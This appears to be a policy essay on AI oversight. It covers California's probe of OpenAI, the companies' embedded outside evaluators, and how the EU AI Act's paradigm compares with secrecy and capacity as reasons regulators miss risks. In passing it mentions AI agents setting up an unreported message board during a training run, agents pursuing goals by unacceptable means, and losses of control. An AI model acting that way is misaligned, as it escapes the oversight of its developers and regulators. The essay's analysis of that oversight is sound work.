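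If California's account is correct, this is good evidence that secrecy can limit a regulator even when the law covers the problem. The state had a legal basis for its investigation, the power to demand documents and staff to read them, so OpenAI's alleged resistance would explain what the state still did not know in November. But most of the 80 incidents may never have been reportable under California's AI safety law. If so, the law's definition of a reportable incident left the state with no routine way to learn about them before the investigation.

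Companies can also give regulators an incomplete picture without hiding an incident. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been accurate, but readers could not tell how close the estimate was to two or how uncertain it was.

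Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some details of its safety work could help malicious actors or are commercially sensitive. This is a good reason not to publish everything, but a weaker reason to withhold those details from a regulator that must keep them confidential.

Liability law gives companies a less respectable reason for secrecy. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that warns companies about engineers reporting possible design flaws by email, because the emails may later help someone sue. If companies follow such advice, part of what looks like a secrecy problem is a side effect of the liability paradigm.

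### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. The companies have carried out these promises differently, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

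| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Embedded evaluators** | Six METR staff | Teams from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| **Access** | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Whatever each agreed assessment needs, such as selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| **Limits on publication** | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | In Apollo's case, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

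Anthropic's new terms improve on its earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the METR review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could assess its reasoning more easily than they could discover something it had left out. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot block METR's conclusions under the new arrangement.

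Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but considers them weaker than what Altman promised. For example, METR can set its own priorities, but the first phase of its assessment covers only OpenAI's largest training run of one type. If agents set up another message board during a smaller run, the assessment would probably not cover it.

Apollo, which has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which is a useful safeguard, although readers would know only that something was missing.

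The case for placing evaluators inside a company rests partly on their ability to test earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This supports the idea that when outsiders examine a model determines what they can see. But the companies arranged earlier scrutiny by contract in a few months, without waiting for legislators to adopt a new paradigm.

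A company can usually revoke authority that it grants by contract. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has close social ties to AI companies, too few staff, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Amodei had pointed to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. The objection about staff is also serious. Six people are a fifth of the 30 employees that *Regulating AI Agents* counted at METR. METR may have grown since, but it now has to assess OpenAI as well.

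Money raises further doubts about independence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

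Embedded evaluators could still help regulators a great deal, because they have the expertise the AI Office lacks and the access California struggled to get. But they have no power to stop a dangerous test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. A statute could fix this by making access compulsory and requiring that unredacted reports go to an authority that can act on them.

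### Combining product safety with fundamental rights

The AI Act adds fundamental rights to product safety law, which seems sensible if each paradigm misses something. Almada and Petit warn that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two traditions.

Using product safety law to protect fundamental rights can weaken that protection, because the question becomes whether a risk is acceptable rather than whether an interference with a right is justified. It can also weaken product safety law, whose main strength is that an inspector can check a product against a clear standard. A laboratory can measure whether a toy's loose part is small enough to choke a child, but it has no comparable test for whether a recruitment system's preference for younger applicants is justified. If standards bodies try to settle such questions, committees drawn largely from industry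 will be making decisions that normally belong to courts. A company might follow their standard and still lose a discrimination case.

Yiyang Mei and Matthew Sag are more sceptical about the rights half of the Act. Gauci (2025), in *The European Union's AI Settlement*, describes them as arguing that the Act uses the language of rights to manage risk, and that its administrative tools serve to coordinate 27 national legal systems. Gauci largely agrees, and compares the Act with two older regimes. Environmental law requires an assessment and public participation before the authorities consent to a project. Money laundering law, which Gauci considers closer to the AI Act, requires banks to assess and manage their own risks and keep records.

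This comparison may make the AI Act look better than it is. A bank must report a suspicious transaction before anyone has shown that a crime took place, whereas the AI Act generally requires a report only after a serious incident has caused one of the listed harms. A duty modelled more closely on money laundering law might have required OpenAI to report the message board in May.

Several provisions of the Act weigh against Mei and Sag's reading. The Act requires some organisations to assess effects on fundamental rights, and it gives equality bodies a way to obtain companies' documents. Article 82 also lets an authority require changes to a high-risk system that has passed the technical assessment and complies with the Act but still poses a risk to fundamental rights. Gauci regards this last power as typical of product safety law. That may be right, but people whose rights are at risk will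 care more about the result than about the power's legal origin.

The Act also leaves data protection and discrimination law in place. Even if it is mainly an administrative statute, the logs and technical files it requires could help people prove claims under those laws. But it requires these records only for high-risk systems, so the clinic's scheduler would probably have none.

### Telling the explanations apart

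One way to tell whether a regulator missed a risk because of the paradigm or because it lacked capacity is to find out where the information about that risk was at the time.

| Where the information was | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| **Nobody had recorded it** | The company had no duty to look, or looked badly |
| **The company had it but did not have to report it** | Paradigm |
| **The company withheld it despite a duty or a lawful demand** | Secrecy |
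| **The authority had it but did not read or understand it** | Capacity |

In May, OpenAI's message board probably belonged in the second row, because staff knew about it but no law clearly required a report. The details of the 80 incidents belong in the third row if California's allegations are true. The fourth row has no well-known example, but this is weak evidence that the AI Office is keeping up with reports, since confidentiality rules would probably keep the public from learning about one the office had overlooked.

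Comparing national authorities would provide stronger evidence. From December 2027, authorities across the EU will start to enforce the same high-risk rules with very different numbers of staff. A German draft law from 2025 planned 100 posts for the country's national body. Suppose another country has a similar number of AI systems but only ten inspectors. If Germany finds 20 agents that pursue their goals by unacceptable means and the other country finds two, the shortage of inspectors probably explains the difference. If both find none, while journalists and patients' groups document 15 in each country, the law itself is the more likely reason the authorities missed them.

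The opposite comparison would keep the staff the same and change the law. If California made developers report any loss of control, even one that injured nobody, and reports increased sharply without any new inspectors, the old definition had probably kept regulators from seeing some incidents. Researchers would have to check that incidents had not become more common, which is quite possible when developers run more agents every month. Embedded evaluators could help, because they might be able to count incidents the same way before and after the change.
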